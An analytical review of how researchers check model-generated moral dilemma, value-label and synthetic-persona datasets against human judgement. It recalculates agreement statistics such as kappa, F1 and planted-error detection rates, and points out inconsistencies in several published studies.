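| Tells a customer that a stale cake is fresh | −1 | −1 |
| Rings up a fresh loaf as yesterday's for the customer who lost her job | −1 | 0 |
| Sweeps the floor | 0 | 0 |
| Holds the door for a customer with a pram | 0 | +1 |
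| Returns a purse that a customer left behind | +1 | +1 |
| Gives his lunch to a homeless man | +1 | +1 |
| Covers a shift for a sick colleague | +1 | +1 |
| Runs into the burning bakery to save a stranger | +2 | +2 |

On five levels, the two match exactly on seven acts out of ten, or 70%. If a difference of one level counts as a match, the score is 100%. If the levels are merged into two, "wrong" (−2 and −1) and "not wrong" (0 and above), the score is 90%. The till becomes a match because −1 and −2 are both "wrong", and the door becomes a match because 0 and +1 are both "not wrong". The loaf is the only remaining disagreement.

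Which items count as matches in the merged score depends on how the categories are merged. If the two categories are "praiseworthy" and "not praiseworthy", the score is again 90%, but the loaf now counts as a match and the door as the mismatch. This hides the disagreement about the loaf, which matters to someone interested in whether Tomas did wrong.

Chance explains part of the rise, because lucky guesses are more common with fewer options. Within-one scoring also makes them more common, and on five levels a random guess would count as a match 52% of the time if the true ratings were spread evenly. But chance doesn't explain all of the rise. In the example, kappa, which corrects for chance, rises from 0.62 on five levels to 0.78 on two, because two of the three disagreements were between levels that were merged.

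Within-one scoring also counts some differences that people care about as agreement, such as "ordinary wrongdoing" versus "no clear moral weight". Moral Composition Arena depends on exact levels, since one of its main tests compares a person who has one extreme virtue and one minor wrong with a person who has two ordinary good deeds. The relevant figure here is therefore the exact agreement rate of 90.4%, although the benchmark's main result held when the researchers regrouped the acts by the human ratings.

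### Advice written to express a chosen value

Blind labelling can also test whether a model followed its prompt. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, studied whether people prefer an AI adviser that shares their conclusion or one that shares their reasons. For each dilemma, they needed arguments for both options from each of two values. In one dilemma, the choice is between going to Maya's thirtieth birthday party and staying home to prepare a work presentation. GPT-5.5 wrote four replies. Two recommended the party, one because Maya needs her friend there and the other because turning up shows discipline and composure under pressure. The other two recommended staying home, one for the sake of the career and the other because a burned-out guest can't be a warm friend.

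Models filtered the dilemmas heavily before any person saw the replies. Park and colleagues started with 200 dilemmas that MoReBench, a collection with expert-written scoring rubrics, had taken from DailyDilemmas. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 narrowed these to 18 in which two opposing values clearly favoured different options. GPT-4.1-mini then read each reply without knowing the intended value, and 12 dilemmas passed its tests.

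In the human check, 42 annotators who did not know the intended labels gave 408 judgements on 80 replies, about five per reply. They identified the intended value in 94% of cases and the recommended option in 98%.

The reported recovery rates appear inconsistent. Annotators recovered the value 92% of the time when a reply argued for an option from the value that normally favours it, and 88% of the time for crossed replies, such as one that argued for going to the party for the sake of one's career. The overall rate of 94% can't be higher than both of these, so either one of the three figures is wrong or they cover different sets of replies. The number of dilemmas is also unclear. The paper says that annotators checked 11, but 11 dilemmas with four replies each make 44 replies, and 80 replies would need 20 dilemmas. The final study used eight. The recovery rate is probably between 88% and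 94%, which is high.

The 94% for the advice and the 86.5% for moral foundations are not directly comparable because the tasks had different numbers of options. Park and colleagues' annotators placed each reply on a six-point scale between two named values, with no middle point, so a random guess would be right half the time. With five foundations in the benchmark's proportions, a random guess would be right about 21% of the time. Correcting for chance gives a kappa of about 0.88 for the advice and 0.83 for the foundations. If the true recovery rate for the advice is 90%, its kappa is 0.80, which is lower than the kappa for the foundations.

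Park and colleagues also tested whether annotators were reading their own values into the text, as someone who cares a lot about achievement might. Every annotator filled in a values questionnaire at the end. Under the selection rule, recovery could differ by at most five percentage points between annotators who shared a reply's value and those who didn't. The rule also required 85% recovery for each reply, so a reply with five judgements could pass only if all five were right, since four out of five is 80%.

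The annotators did much worse at telling the reasons apart. They compared two replies that recommended the same option and rated how different the reasons were, from 1 (same reason) to 5 (clearly different). The average was 3.02, and only 24% of ratings were 4 or 5. GPT-4.1-mini had rated a similar question, and every pair that passed its filter scored at least 4. So readers could nearly always pick the intended value from two named ones, but they often saw little difference between a reply about friendship and a reply about reputation. The 94% shows that the intended value is recognisable in the text, but not that readers would notice it without the prompt.

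### Labels for each step of a model's reasoning

In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had several models answer questions from three existing moral benchmarks in four written steps. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, then produced about 25,000 labels recording which ethical theories each step drew on, whether the shifts between theories made sense, and, for a sample, how coherent the whole chain of reasoning was.

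Three graduate research assistants with a background in moral philosophy or ethics checked a sample. For each of the three tasks, each assistant judged 30 items, 20 of which were shared by all three, for a total of 50 different items and 90 answers per task.

| Task | What the annotators did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Theories | Split 100 points among five ethical theories for one step | Average cosine similarity of 0.859 with the model's split |
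| Shifts | Said whether a move from one theory to the next was logically justified | "Justified" in 94.4% of answers (85 of 90) |
| Coherence | Rated the whole chain from 0 to 100 | Average of 81 for every type of chain; the model's averages were 92, 65 and 60 |

Only the first task was a clean blind check. Cosine similarity compares the proportions of two splits. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have no theory in common. But the model usually spread its points widely, and two wide spreads are always fairly similar. The examples that Huang and colleagues print include two GPT-5 chains on the ETHICS benchmark, with the model's splits for all eight steps. An annotator who ignored the text and gave every theory 20 points would score 0.92 on average against those splits, higher than the real annotators' 0.859.

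Eight steps are too few for a firm conclusion, and annotators who committed strongly to one theory would score worse even when the model ranked the same theory first. But the comparison shows that 0.859 is weak evidence of agreement. Huang and colleagues call the agreement "moderate". It would be more useful to know how often the person and the model ranked the same theory first, because the study's measure of how often models switch theories uses only the top one. In five of those eight steps, the top theory led by only five points.

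The 94.4% for the second task is how often people said yes, not how often they agreed with the model's answers. The annotators also saw the names of the theories the model had assigned to each step, so for those names the task was close to an approval check.

The model answered the same question about the shifts and seems to have labeled almost all of them unjustified. Huang and colleagues scored each chain by counting a justified shift as the model's confidence (between 0 and 1) and an unjustified one as 0, then averaging. A chain with no shifts automatically scored 1. Llama-3.3-70B averaged 0.191 over all its chains. About 17.7% of them never changed theory, which contributes 0.177 to that average, so the remaining 82% must have averaged about 0.02. If the scoring worked as described, the people and the model gave opposite answers to nearly every question, although the paper counts the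 94.4% as human support for the model's labels.

The third task failed, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. The annotators' average ratings were 81.2 for chains that kept to one theory, 81.3 for an intermediate group and 81.2 for the chains that mixed theories most. The instructions told them to rate chains with three or more switches between 20 and 50, but nobody did. Of the 90 ratings, 35 were exactly 80. The form printed each chain's category above it, so the check wasn't really blind. It also left out the theory the model had assigned to each step, which the model could see when it gave its own ratings. Because of a mix-up in the data, the person and the model had judged the same text for only 36 ratings. The flat scores could mean either that readers don't find changes of theory incoherent or that the annotators weren't paying much attention.

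### Agreement on verdicts and on reasons

Many model-generated datasets consist largely of reasons, such as the values that count for or against an act. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* tested whether people who agree with a model about whether an act is wrong also agree with it about why. It used 500 human-written items from ETHICS, a benchmark that draws on scenarios by crowdworkers and Reddit users, taking 100 unchanged from each of the benchmark's five domains. The results therefore show how well models label moral situations, but not what problems arise when models also write them.

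For each item, three people from a pool of five gave a verdict and a reason, and seven models filled in the same form. Pairs of people gave the same verdict 88.1% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the human majority 88.9%, 88.7% and 88.3% of the time.

These models agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, although the reported kappas are higher for the models (0.85 to 0.86, against 0.755 between people). The raw agreement rates are almost identical, so the difference must come from the agreement expected by chance, which works out at 51% for the people and only 22% for the models. Every verdict had two options, so a figure near 50% is right. The calculation for the models probably pooled the labels of all five domains into one list of ten, which makes a chance match look much rarer. With chance agreement at 51%, the models' kappa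 would be about 0.76 or 0.77.

The form's questions about reasons differed by domain. In deontology, where the items are excuses for not doing a duty, annotators said whether the excuse was irrelevant, impossible to fulfil, morally right or morally wrong. In justice, they chose from a short list that included "deserved" and "not deserved". They could also tick any of ten principles, such as avoiding harm or keeping promises, for acts they judged wrong and for excuses that raised a moral issue. The researchers compared the ticked lists using Jaccard overlap, which is the number of principles that both sides ticked divided by the number that at least one side ticked.

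| Field | Person and person | Person and model | Model and model (three strongest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology: status of the excuse | 0.632 | 0.537 | 0.767 |
| Justice: reason | 0.727 | 0.648 | 0.760 |
| Commonsense morality: principles (overlap) | 0.420 | 0.350 | 0.687 |
| Deontology: principles (overlap) | 0.265 | 0.235 | 0.478 |

Agreement is clearly lower on reasons than on verdicts, but most of the drop has little to do with models, because people also agree with each other much less about reasons. Some of the drop arises because the status of an excuse has four options instead of two, and because overlap is a strict measure for lists. If one person ticks "harm" and another ticks "harm" and "respect", the overlap is only 0.5, although they hardly disagree. The part specific to models is the gap between the first two columns, which runs from 3 to 10 points. The middle column covers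 all seven models, including some weaker open ones, so the gap for the strongest models could be smaller.

People and models can differ consistently even when the gap between them is small. In one deontology item, someone who is asked whether they should pay cash at a toll booth says no, because they stole the car. Every person and every model rejects this excuse. Two of the three people call it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models call it morally wrong, which is a judgment about the theft. Across the domain, people most often chose "irrelevant" (37.9%), while the strongest models chose "morally wrong" 57.0% of the time. People also named promise-keeping more often than any other principle in this domain (26.9% of mentions), and the models rarely did. The strongest models agree with each other about reasons more than people do, so their preference isn't random noise.

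The five annotators share a broadly Central European background, so their emphasis on promises may not be universal. Still, a generator that behaved like these models would probably omit promise-keeping from many of its value lists, and a check that collected only people's verdicts would give it a score of about 88%.

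## Checks by authors and small expert teams

Before anyone else sees a dataset, its builders often check it themselves or ask a few colleagues to. They mainly want to know whether the prompts work, which items to throw out and which instructions to fix. Authors suit this job because they know the definitions. They are less suited to showing that the labels are right, because they also know what each item is supposed to contain. Someone who wrote the prompt for Tomas's dilemma knows that the generator had to supply values on both sides, and will probably read "fairness: opposes" the way they meant it, whereas an independent annotator sees only the dilemma and the label.

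Readers can't always tell what kind of check a paper used. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) reviews 27 papers in leading journals that used language models to measure something, mostly by labelling text. The people who supplied the comparison labels ranged from domain experts to students, and the researchers often didn't report who they were. One team compared the model with people on 50 of 68,000 posts. *Towards Evaluation Guidelines for Empirical Studies involving LLMs* (2024) recommends that people validate at least part of a model's output. It gives an example sentence in which engineers review 20% of the annotations and reach an inter-rater reliability of 90%, but the sentence doesn't make clear whether the engineers agreed with one another or with the model.

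### One author and twenty questions

*From Stability to Inconsistency* (Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,079 dilemmas to test which moral foundations language models favour. For each dilemma, GPT-4o wrote a situation and six possible actions, one for each of the five foundations described earlier and one for liberty. In the printed example, a manager at a small software company finds a flaw that could expose users' personal data. The care action is to warn the users at once, the loyalty action is to fix the flaw within the team first, and the sanctity action is to halt all other projects and concentrate on "cleansing" the software. Each action comes with its foundation label, so a model that chooses the cleansing counts as preferring sanctity.

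GPT-4o also graded the dilemmas it had generated. With help from moral psychologists, the researchers had written 14 rules for a good dilemma and turned them into 20 questions. GPT-4o answered these for more than 2,500 dilemmas, and the researchers kept those that combined the highest scores with the best balance of foundations. One author then graded 10% of the dilemmas on the same rules, and GPT-4o's scores agreed with the author's in over 92% of cases.

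The 92% measures how often one person and GPT-4o agreed on whether a dilemma followed the rules, not on which action is right. Only six of the 20 questions test the labels, by asking whether an action accurately represents its foundation. The rest ask, for example, whether the text is in the first person, whether it is clear who is deciding, and whether one action mentions another. Jotautaitė and colleagues don't split the figure by question. If a "case" is one answer to one question, agreement on the six label questions could be as low as 73%, with perfect agreement on the other 14.

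Agreement also includes cases where the author and GPT-4o both judged that an action failed to represent its foundation properly. Jotautaitė and colleagues report that the final dataset represents care in 1,068 scenarios but loyalty in 821, liberty in 806 and sanctity in 803. Every scenario has all six actions, so these look like counts of the actions that GPT-4o judged to represent their foundation properly. If so, about 16% of all actions failed that test, including a quarter of the sanctity actions, and the author could have agreed with GPT-4o about every failure. This affects the study's main result, that models choose care and fairness most and rarely choose sanctity or loyalty, because some of the unpopular actions may just be poor examples. The researchers acknowledge that some foundations were harder to represent than others.

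The printed example also seems to break two of the rules, that actions should not use words closely tied to their foundation and should not justify themselves. The authority action ends with "respecting the hierarchy", although the researchers' definition of authority begins with respect for hierarchy, and the fairness action ends with "ensuring justice and accountability". A second reader, new to the project, might have noticed this. With only one reader, there is no way to know how often another person would have given the same grades.

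### Matching generated dilemmas to real ones

Chiu and colleagues tested whether the dilemmas in DailyDilemmas resemble those that people really face. They sampled 30 posts from a Reddit forum that collects the most disputed cases in which people describe a quarrel and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. For each post, they used software that scores how close two texts are in meaning to find the three nearest dilemmas in the dataset. They then judged half of the resulting 90 dilemmas to be similar to their matching posts.

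A dilemma had to meet only one of four criteria. It could share the post's situation or conflict, cover one of several conflicts in the post, describe something the writer might face later, or tell a similar story from another person's side. In one post, a father of two small boys said his wife had asked him to give up his fortnightly game of Dungeons & Dragons. Both raters accepted a dilemma about a keen video gamer whose new partner feels neglected. They disagreed about one involving a single parent with two jobs and a child in poor mental health. Both rejected one about a musician whose music takes time away from the children, though many readers would call it the closest of the three.

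Chiu and colleagues report an F1 score of 85.7% and a kappa of 0.526. F1 usually compares a model's answers with the correct ones, but here it compares two raters. The figures fit only one breakdown of the 30 posts:

| | Rater B: at least one similar dilemma | Rater B: none |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: at least one similar dilemma** | 18 posts | 2 posts |
| **Rater A: none** | 4 posts | 6 posts |

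The raters agreed on 24 of the 30 posts, or 80%, compared with 58% expected by chance. F1 is higher because it ignores the six posts on which both raters said "none". Agreement on individual dilemmas may have been lower, since the game-playing father's post counts as agreement even though the raters disagreed about the single parent.

Chiu and colleagues started from real posts and searched for the nearest generated dilemmas, so their check tests resemblance in only one direction. A match shows that something in the dataset resembles the post, but not that a typical generated dilemma is realistic. The dataset could do well on this check even if only a hundred of its 1,360 dilemmas were lifelike and the rest were absurd.

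The raters didn't look at the value labels, some of which are strange. In a dilemma about whether to eat a disliked dish at a friend's house, GPT-4 listed "professionalism" as a value of health care providers because they would have to treat the guest who fell ill from eating it. A dilemma can closely match a real post and still have strange labels.

A second test checked the value labels more directly. Chiu and colleagues took five posts whose dilemmas had matched well and searched the top-level comments for the values GPT-4 had listed, including synonyms and related word forms. They found 60% of the values, with a standard deviation of 14 points. But the test had no baseline, and words like "trust" and "respect" probably appear under most posts about a quarrel. A comment containing "honesty" also counts as a match even if the commenter thinks honesty favours the opposite action or is talking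 about a different person. The dataset's results depend on which value goes with which action. A word search can't test that, and the people who later re-annotated some of the dilemmas were answering other questions.

### Sorting scenarios into games

*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies what language models do when two parties with a lot at stake each have to make a choice, such as rival countries deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. GPT-5.1 wrote the scenarios, 1,535 in the current version, and based each one on one of six games from game theory. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither defected. In Chicken, the worst outcome for both sides occurs when both are aggressive. The game assigned to a scenario matters because it sets the payoffs, which determine the choice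 that counts as best for the two sides together.

Two members of the research team each sorted 30 scenarios, five per game, into the six games. They saw only the story as told by each side, without payoffs or labels. They chose the same game for 26 of the 30 scenarios (86.7%), with a kappa of 0.84.

This check resembles blind relabelling but omits the comparison with the generator's label. Both figures measure agreement between the two annotators. Cobben and colleagues present them as evidence that people can recognise the intended game, but don't report how often either annotator did so. The annotators differed on four of the 30 scenarios, and at most one of them was right on each, so on average they matched the intended game on at most 28 scenarios, or 93%. The actual rate could be calculated without further annotation, because the dataset already records the intended game for each scenario.

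Taking five scenarios per game keeps chance agreement at about one in six, which is why kappa is so close to the raw agreement rate. But it also means that a sixth of the sample comes from No Conflict, a game in which the same choice is best for everyone. No Conflict makes up only 2% of the dataset and is probably one of the easier games to recognise.

Cobben and colleagues also wrote a program that checks each scenario's payoffs against the definition of its game, and 1,530 of the 1,535 scenarios passed. The program can check every scenario without relying on anyone's judgment because a Prisoner's Dilemma, unlike fairness, has an exact definition. But it checks only the numbers, while the benchmark's main test gives models only the story. A person has to read the story to judge whether it describes the same game as the numbers.

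### Arguments written to be wrong

Based on the acknowledgements, the judges for *Beyond Ethical Alignment* appear to have come from outside the author team. They evaluated two kinds of reasoning by GPT-4o and covered nearly all of it.

GPT-4o turned abstract values into precepts, which are specific rules for a situation. The researchers paired 40 scenarios with five values each, and GPT-4o explained how it derived each precept from its value. Judges rated the 200 explanations from 1 (flawed) to 4 (convincing), or marked them "N/A" if the value was irrelevant to the scenario.

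| Rating | Precepts |
|---|---|
| 4 | 71 |
| 3 | 46 |
| 2 | 36 |
| 1 | 12 |
| N/A | 35 |

The 35 cases in which the value was judged irrelevant (17.5%) partly reflect the study's design, because the researchers applied all five values to every scenario, whether or not they fitted. They also instructed GPT-4o to flag irrelevant values, so its output may have matched the judge's view in some of the 35. The 48 precepts rated 1 or 2 are better evidence of error. They make up 29% of the 165 for which the judges thought the value relevant.

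One case concerns Clara, who learns that her father is cheating elderly people. When asked what loyalty requires, GPT-4o wrote that loyalty should not come at the expense of justice and accountability. The advice is sensible but doesn't follow from loyalty, and the judge gave it a 1. ValuePrism's annotators might well have approved it.

For the second kind of reasoning, GPT-4o received an action and a precept and wrote one argument that the action satisfies the precept and another that the action contradicts it. This produced 545 pairs of arguments, or 1,090 in total.

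| Argument that the action | Correct | Incorrect | Bad sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| satisfies the precept | 305 | 166 | 74 |
| contradicts the precept | 256 | 270 | 13 |

The "incorrect" column adds up to 44% of GPT-4o's arguments, but this is not an error rate, because the researchers wanted some arguments to be wrong. The benchmark tests whether other models can tell good moral reasoning from bad, and the researchers told the judges that at least one argument in each pair should normally be wrong. If GPT-4o had done exactly what the researchers asked, the judges would have marked about half its arguments incorrect. The actual share is lower partly because the judges sometimes accepted both arguments in a pair. They marked 561 arguments correct, which is more than the number of pairs, so both arguments must have passed in at least 16 pairs.

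The "bad sample" column is closer to a count of generator errors. It contains 87 arguments, 8% of the total, most of which were bad because GPT-4o argued for the wrong side. Far more of them were supposed to argue that the action satisfies the precept than that it violates it, perhaps because it is hard to argue that someone who lies is being honest.

Judges agreed with each other moderately well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.68 for the precepts and 0.70 for the arguments. These figures come from samples of a little over 200 and don't measure agreement with GPT-4o.

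### Four annotators and every item

*RoleCDE* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model playing a role will act on the role's values when they clash with ordinary morality. GPT-4o wrote the role, the situation and two opposing values, one from the role and one from morality. It then wrote an easy, a medium and a hard dilemma around the clash. Four volunteers from different professions independently reviewed each of the 7,957 resulting groups of three dilemmas twice. A fifth person, the group leader, decided whenever the four were not unanimous.

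| | How strong is the value conflict? | Are the three dilemmas valid and in order? |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | three levels | yes or no |
| Passed by all four | 5,429 groups (68.2%) | 7,337 groups (92.2%) |
| Sent to the leader | 2,528 groups (31.8%) | 620 groups (7.8%) |
| Correlation between pairs of annotators | 0.59 to 0.72 | 0.53 to 0.58 |

The 68% counts only the cases where all four raters gave the top rating. The share of individual ratings that were the top one could be anywhere from 68%, if all four withheld it whenever one did, to 92%, if only one rater withheld it in each of the other cases.

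The correlations show that the annotators tended to doubt the same groups, but not how often they gave the same rating. If one annotator had rated every group one level below another, their correlation would be 1 even though they never gave the same rating. Lai and colleagues write that 2 stood for a significant conflict, but the annotator guidelines they print give significant conflicts a 0. The annotators must have used the scale in the same direction, or some of the correlations would be negative.

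It isn't clear what the review changed. Lai and colleagues describe it as a way to remove cases where the conflict is ambiguous, but the released dataset has 23,871 dilemmas, exactly three for each of the 7,957 groups. So the leader dropped none of the 2,528 disputed groups, though some of the text may have changed.

The annotators also didn't have to say whether the role's value suited the role. One role is a community leader who helps to connect the neighbourhood and reports local problems, and GPT-4o gave it the value "Champion individual autonomy and personal gain over communal considerations". This value conflicts with community harmony, so the group should pass the conflict check easily. But few people would expect a community leader to hold it, and a model that ignores it may be playing the role well. The guidelines for the second check required annotators to reject dilemmas that contradict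 the role profile, which could have caught some cases. Still, the study's main finding, that models side with morality over the role, relies on role values that nobody checked directly.

### What coverage and independence add

| Dataset | Share checked | Checkers | Who agreed with whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jotautaitė and colleagues | 10% of dilemmas | one author | the author and GPT-4o |
| DailyDilemmas | 90 of 1,360, picked as nearest matches | the authors | two authors |
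| GT-HarmBench | 30 of 1,535 | two team members | the two team members |
| *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, precepts | all 200 | outside judges | the judges |
| RoleCDE | all 7,957 groups | four volunteers and a leader | the volunteers |

A random sample of a few hundred items is usually enough for a stable estimate of the agreement rate. Checking every item also lets builders correct or remove each bad one. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* used its judges' ratings as the benchmark's labels, so an argument that GPT-4o got wrong is now a correctly labelled example of bad reasoning. RoleCDE kept all its disputed groups, so it gained much less from the checking.

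When checkers work independently of one another, their agreement shows whether people can answer the question consistently. The DailyDilemmas raters differed on six posts, which is useful information that a lone grader can't provide. Using checkers from outside the project shows whether a label makes sense to someone who doesn't know what the builders had in mind. Authors don't always judge their own work generously, and Chiu and colleagues rejected half of their own matches. But two people who wrote the definitions together may agree on a label that would puzzle anyone else, which would raise their kappa.

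Human checks don't catch wrong labels unless the checkers are asked about the labels. Lai and colleagues' four volunteers made about 64,000 judgements between them, which at 30 seconds each would take more than 130 hours per person. At the same speed, each volunteer could have answered three questions about each of 500 randomly sampled groups, including whether the role value fits the role, in about 13 hours. Errors would have remained in the rest of the dataset, but the researchers could have estimated how many.

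## Agreement on synthetic personas and their preferences

Some datasets contain invented people as well as invented situations. The builder writes a profile of a person, asks a question on that person's behalf, offers two answers and has a model pick the one the person would prefer. This choice is called a persona label. For example, Ines is 61, owns a bakery, goes to church, votes conservative and hates waste. She asks a chatbot whether her staff may give discounts to regulars who are short of money. One answer suggests a small weekly allowance that staff can give away at their discretion, and the other suggests charging everyone the same. The model picks the allowance as the answer Ines would prefer.

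A check can test three things here:

- Is the profile coherent? A churchgoing bakery owner of 61 is easy to believe in, but a bakery owner who has never worked is not.
- Does the choice fit the profile? Readers might pick the allowance for Ines because of the church, or the single price because of her politics.
- Would real people like Ines choose the allowance? To find out, researchers have to ask some of them, or use a survey that already has.

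Readers can easily test whether a preference fits a persona such as Ines, a conservative shopkeeper, by imagining themselves as her. But readers and a language model may share the same mistaken picture of conservative shopkeepers, and they will then agree with each other even though both are wrong.

### People and models playing the same person

Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) built *PERSONA*, a test bed for models that adapt to different users. They took attributes such as age, job and income from census survey records of real Americans, and GPT-4 removed about 8.5% of the combinations as inconsistent. They added personality scores and a list of quirks, and GPT-4 wrote the open-ended parts of each profile, such as lifestyle. This produced 1,586 personas.

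The questions came from PRISM, a collection of real people's conversations with language models. GPT-4 picked out the controversial ones, and 3,868 remained after filtering. Each of the 1,586 personas got 200 of them at random. GPT-4 answered each question without seeing the persona's profile, then criticised its answer from the persona's point of view and rewrote it. The persona is always labelled as preferring the rewritten answer. This gives 317,200 labelled pairs of answers.

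GPT-4 checked the profiles for coherence. One profile that Castricato and colleagues print describes a ten-year-old girl in third grade who is "Too young to have political views". Her profile is coherent, but it is hard to know what her label on a controversial political question would mean.

For the human study, the researchers recruited 80 people through Prolific to play 20 personas, with four people per persona. They gave each person ten questions with two possible answers and asked them to choose as the persona would, whatever their own preference, and to justify every choice in writing. For each persona, the researchers took the majority answer of three participants and kept the fourth as a spare. Several language models then played the same personas, and the researchers used kappa to measure how well the models' choices matched the people's.

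GPT-4's kappas were mostly between 0.6 and 0.8. If people and the model chose each option about equally often, chance agreement is 50%, and those kappas correspond to raw agreement of 80% to 90%. On ten questions that is one or two mismatches, so a kappa of 0.6 differs from one of 0.8 by only about one answer. With 200 questions in all, the study is too small to show much about how agreement varies between kinds of persona.

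Castricato and colleagues plot agreement between two people as a baseline but give no number for it in the text, so it is hard to say how close GPT-4 came to human level. Their text and chart caption also differ on which models were erratic. According to the text, Llama-3 70B and Mistral Large agreed with people more than GPT-4 and Qwen 2 72B did, and the last two were more erratic. The caption also puts Llama-3 among the models with the highest agreement but lists it with GPT-4 as erratic, probably by mistake for Qwen 2. On either reading, GPT-4, which wrote and labelled the dataset, was not the best of the four at matching people.

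### GPT-4's agreement with itself

*PERSONA* also reports a higher figure, from a test in which GPT-4 played a persona and chose between the original answer and the rewritten one. It chose the rewrite 96% of the time. Castricato and colleagues present this as a test of their assumption that personas always prefer the rewrite. But GPT-4 wrote both answers and judged between them, with no person involved. If GPT-4 associates conservative shopkeepers with a dislike of charity, it will rewrite the answer for such a persona accordingly and then choose the rewrite on the persona's behalf. The 96% shows that GPT-4 can recognise its own tailoring.

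The rewriting prompt also stated that the person prefers short answers and required GPT-4 to make the new version shorter than the old one. If GPT-4 followed this instruction, anyone could reproduce nearly every label by choosing the shorter answer, without reading the profile.

The 96% is difficult to reconcile with the kappas from the human study. If GPT-4 had also chosen the rewritten answer 96% of the time there, it would have chosen it on all ten questions for about two thirds of the personas, and their kappas would be no higher than zero. Most personas had kappas of 0.6 to 0.8, so GPT-4's choices must have varied more. The two figures therefore probably describe different kinds of pairs, and the human study does not confirm the 96%.

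### How the material changes the result

Other studies have also compared people with a model judge, a language model that chooses on a persona's behalf. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), nine computer science graduate students made 419 choices between two replies to the same user, picking the more personalised and useful one. The model judge matched their majority choice 90.14% of the time, with a kappa of 0.80. People and models can partly judge usefulness without the profile, so some of this agreement may be about which reply was better in general.

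*From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) shows that agreement between people and model judges can fall sharply. Both chose between replies on behalf of a persona, first for ordinary prompts and then for prompts personalised to the user.

| Who agreed with whom | Original prompts | Personalised prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 94.4% | 40.0% |
| A person and a model | 89.5% | 50.0% |
| Two models | 90.9% | 100.0% |

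The personalised set was small, and the researchers chose its items because the models agreed on them, so the 100% is expected. The 40% has a margin of error of 43 points either way. Still, people disagreed with each other on items where the models were unanimous. A dataset builder who treated agreement between models as a sign of a clear label would have kept these items.

An approval check in *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (2026) produced a much higher figure. Annotators saw 200 generated value conflicts in which each option was labelled with the preference it expressed, and they judged more than 98% of the labels correct. This is easier than judging fit, because the annotators only had to recognise a preference in the text of an option.

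### Plausible one at a time

*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (Xuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simulated people using a smart assistant that interrupts with suggestions. It used 1,000 adult personas from a published collection based on US census statistics. GPT-4.1 wrote a week of activities for each persona, and a simulated user then said whether a given interruption was welcome, why, and how the assistant should phrase it. This produced about 100,000 training examples.

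Five people checked 600 of these. All five rated 100 of the examples, and each of the other 500 had a single rater, for 1,000 ratings in total. The raters saw the profile, the activity and the generated preference, and marked each example usable, borderline or unusable.

| Counting rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Ratings of "usable" | 67.4% |
| Ratings of "usable" or "borderline" | 92.3% |
| Examples that most of the five raters found at least borderline | 99% of 100 |

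The 99% is the least informative of these figures. If each rater had called 7.7% of examples unusable at random, at least three of the five would have rejected the same example only about 0.4% of the time, so nearly every example would have passed whatever its quality. The 67.4% is a better guide for someone who wants to train on the data, since raters expressed some doubt in about a third of their ratings.

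The raters also scored the examples on five-point scales, with averages of 4.07 for relevance to the activity and 3.88 for how well the preference matched the profile. Both scores measure the raters' approval of the examples.

Raters who judge examples one at a time can miss implausible patterns in the whole collection. Xuan and colleagues compared the activities with the American Time Use Survey, after reweighting its respondents to resemble their personas. Work and productivity made up 24.0% of the synthetic activities and 6.5% of the real ones, while transport made up 8.0% and 17.4%, respectively. A rater has no reason to object to one persona's afternoon of emails, because the excess of work is visible only in the totals. Xuan and colleagues claim that the population is plausible, but not that any single persona behaves like a real individual.

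### Planted errors

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *S²-MAS*, built a resource of 500 million household personas for simulating economic decisions. Six human raters compared written descriptions of 100 personas with the 44 data fields behind each one, and scored them from 1 to 5 for accuracy, avoiding unsupported inferences, coverage of important facts, internal consistency and overall fidelity. The 3,000 scores averaged 4.57. Nobody judged what the personas would choose, so the scores don't show whether preferences fit the personas.

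Two AI judges, DeepSeek Flash and GLM Flash, scored the same descriptions. Each came within one point of the raters' average on 470 of 500 comparisons, or 94%. Li and colleagues then planted one known error in each of the 100 descriptions and counted how often a judge lowered the relevant score by at least one point. A similar test could have been run on ValuePrism.

| Planted error | DeepSeek | GLM |
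|---|---|---|
| Changed fact | 18 of 25 | 23 of 23 |
| Unsupported addition | 11 of 25 | 23 of 24 |
| Missing fact | 2 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Contradiction | 19 of 25 | 24 of 25 |

DeepSeek missed 22 of 24 omissions and GLM missed none, yet both had scored 94% for agreement with people. The agreement score did not reflect this difference because the original descriptions contained so few omissions. The raters gave coverage the top score 591 times out of 600, so never noticing a missing fact would barely lower a judge's agreement score.

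Other published averages support this. The raters averaged 4.285 for avoiding unsupported inferences and 4.225 for overall fidelity. GLM's averages were 0.715 and 0.775 higher, which is exactly 5 in each case, so it must have given all 100 descriptions the top score on both measures. DeepSeek's averages work out to 4.99 and 5. On these two measures, a program that always printed "5" would have agreed with the raters as well as either judge did. The 94% mostly reflects how often people gave high scores.

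Nobody can read all 500 million descriptions, so a builder would be tempted to let a judge with 94% agreement screen the rest. DeepSeek would pass most descriptions that left out someone's debts. GLM is the better screen, but it overreacts to contradictions. After one was planted, only 58% of its scores on the unaffected measures stayed at 4 or above. Li and colleagues report the planted-error test only for the AI judges, so the 591 top scores for coverage could mean that the descriptions were complete or that the raters didn't notice the gaps.

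### Answers from real people

*Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 papers published at leading AI conferences between 2023 and 2025, including *PERSONA*. Only 22 (35%) discussed in their main text how well their personas represent a population, and 38 (60%) used constructed settings unlikely to reflect how people really use language models. A paper can also discuss representativeness, and match its personas to the census on age and income, without testing whether they make the same choices as real people.

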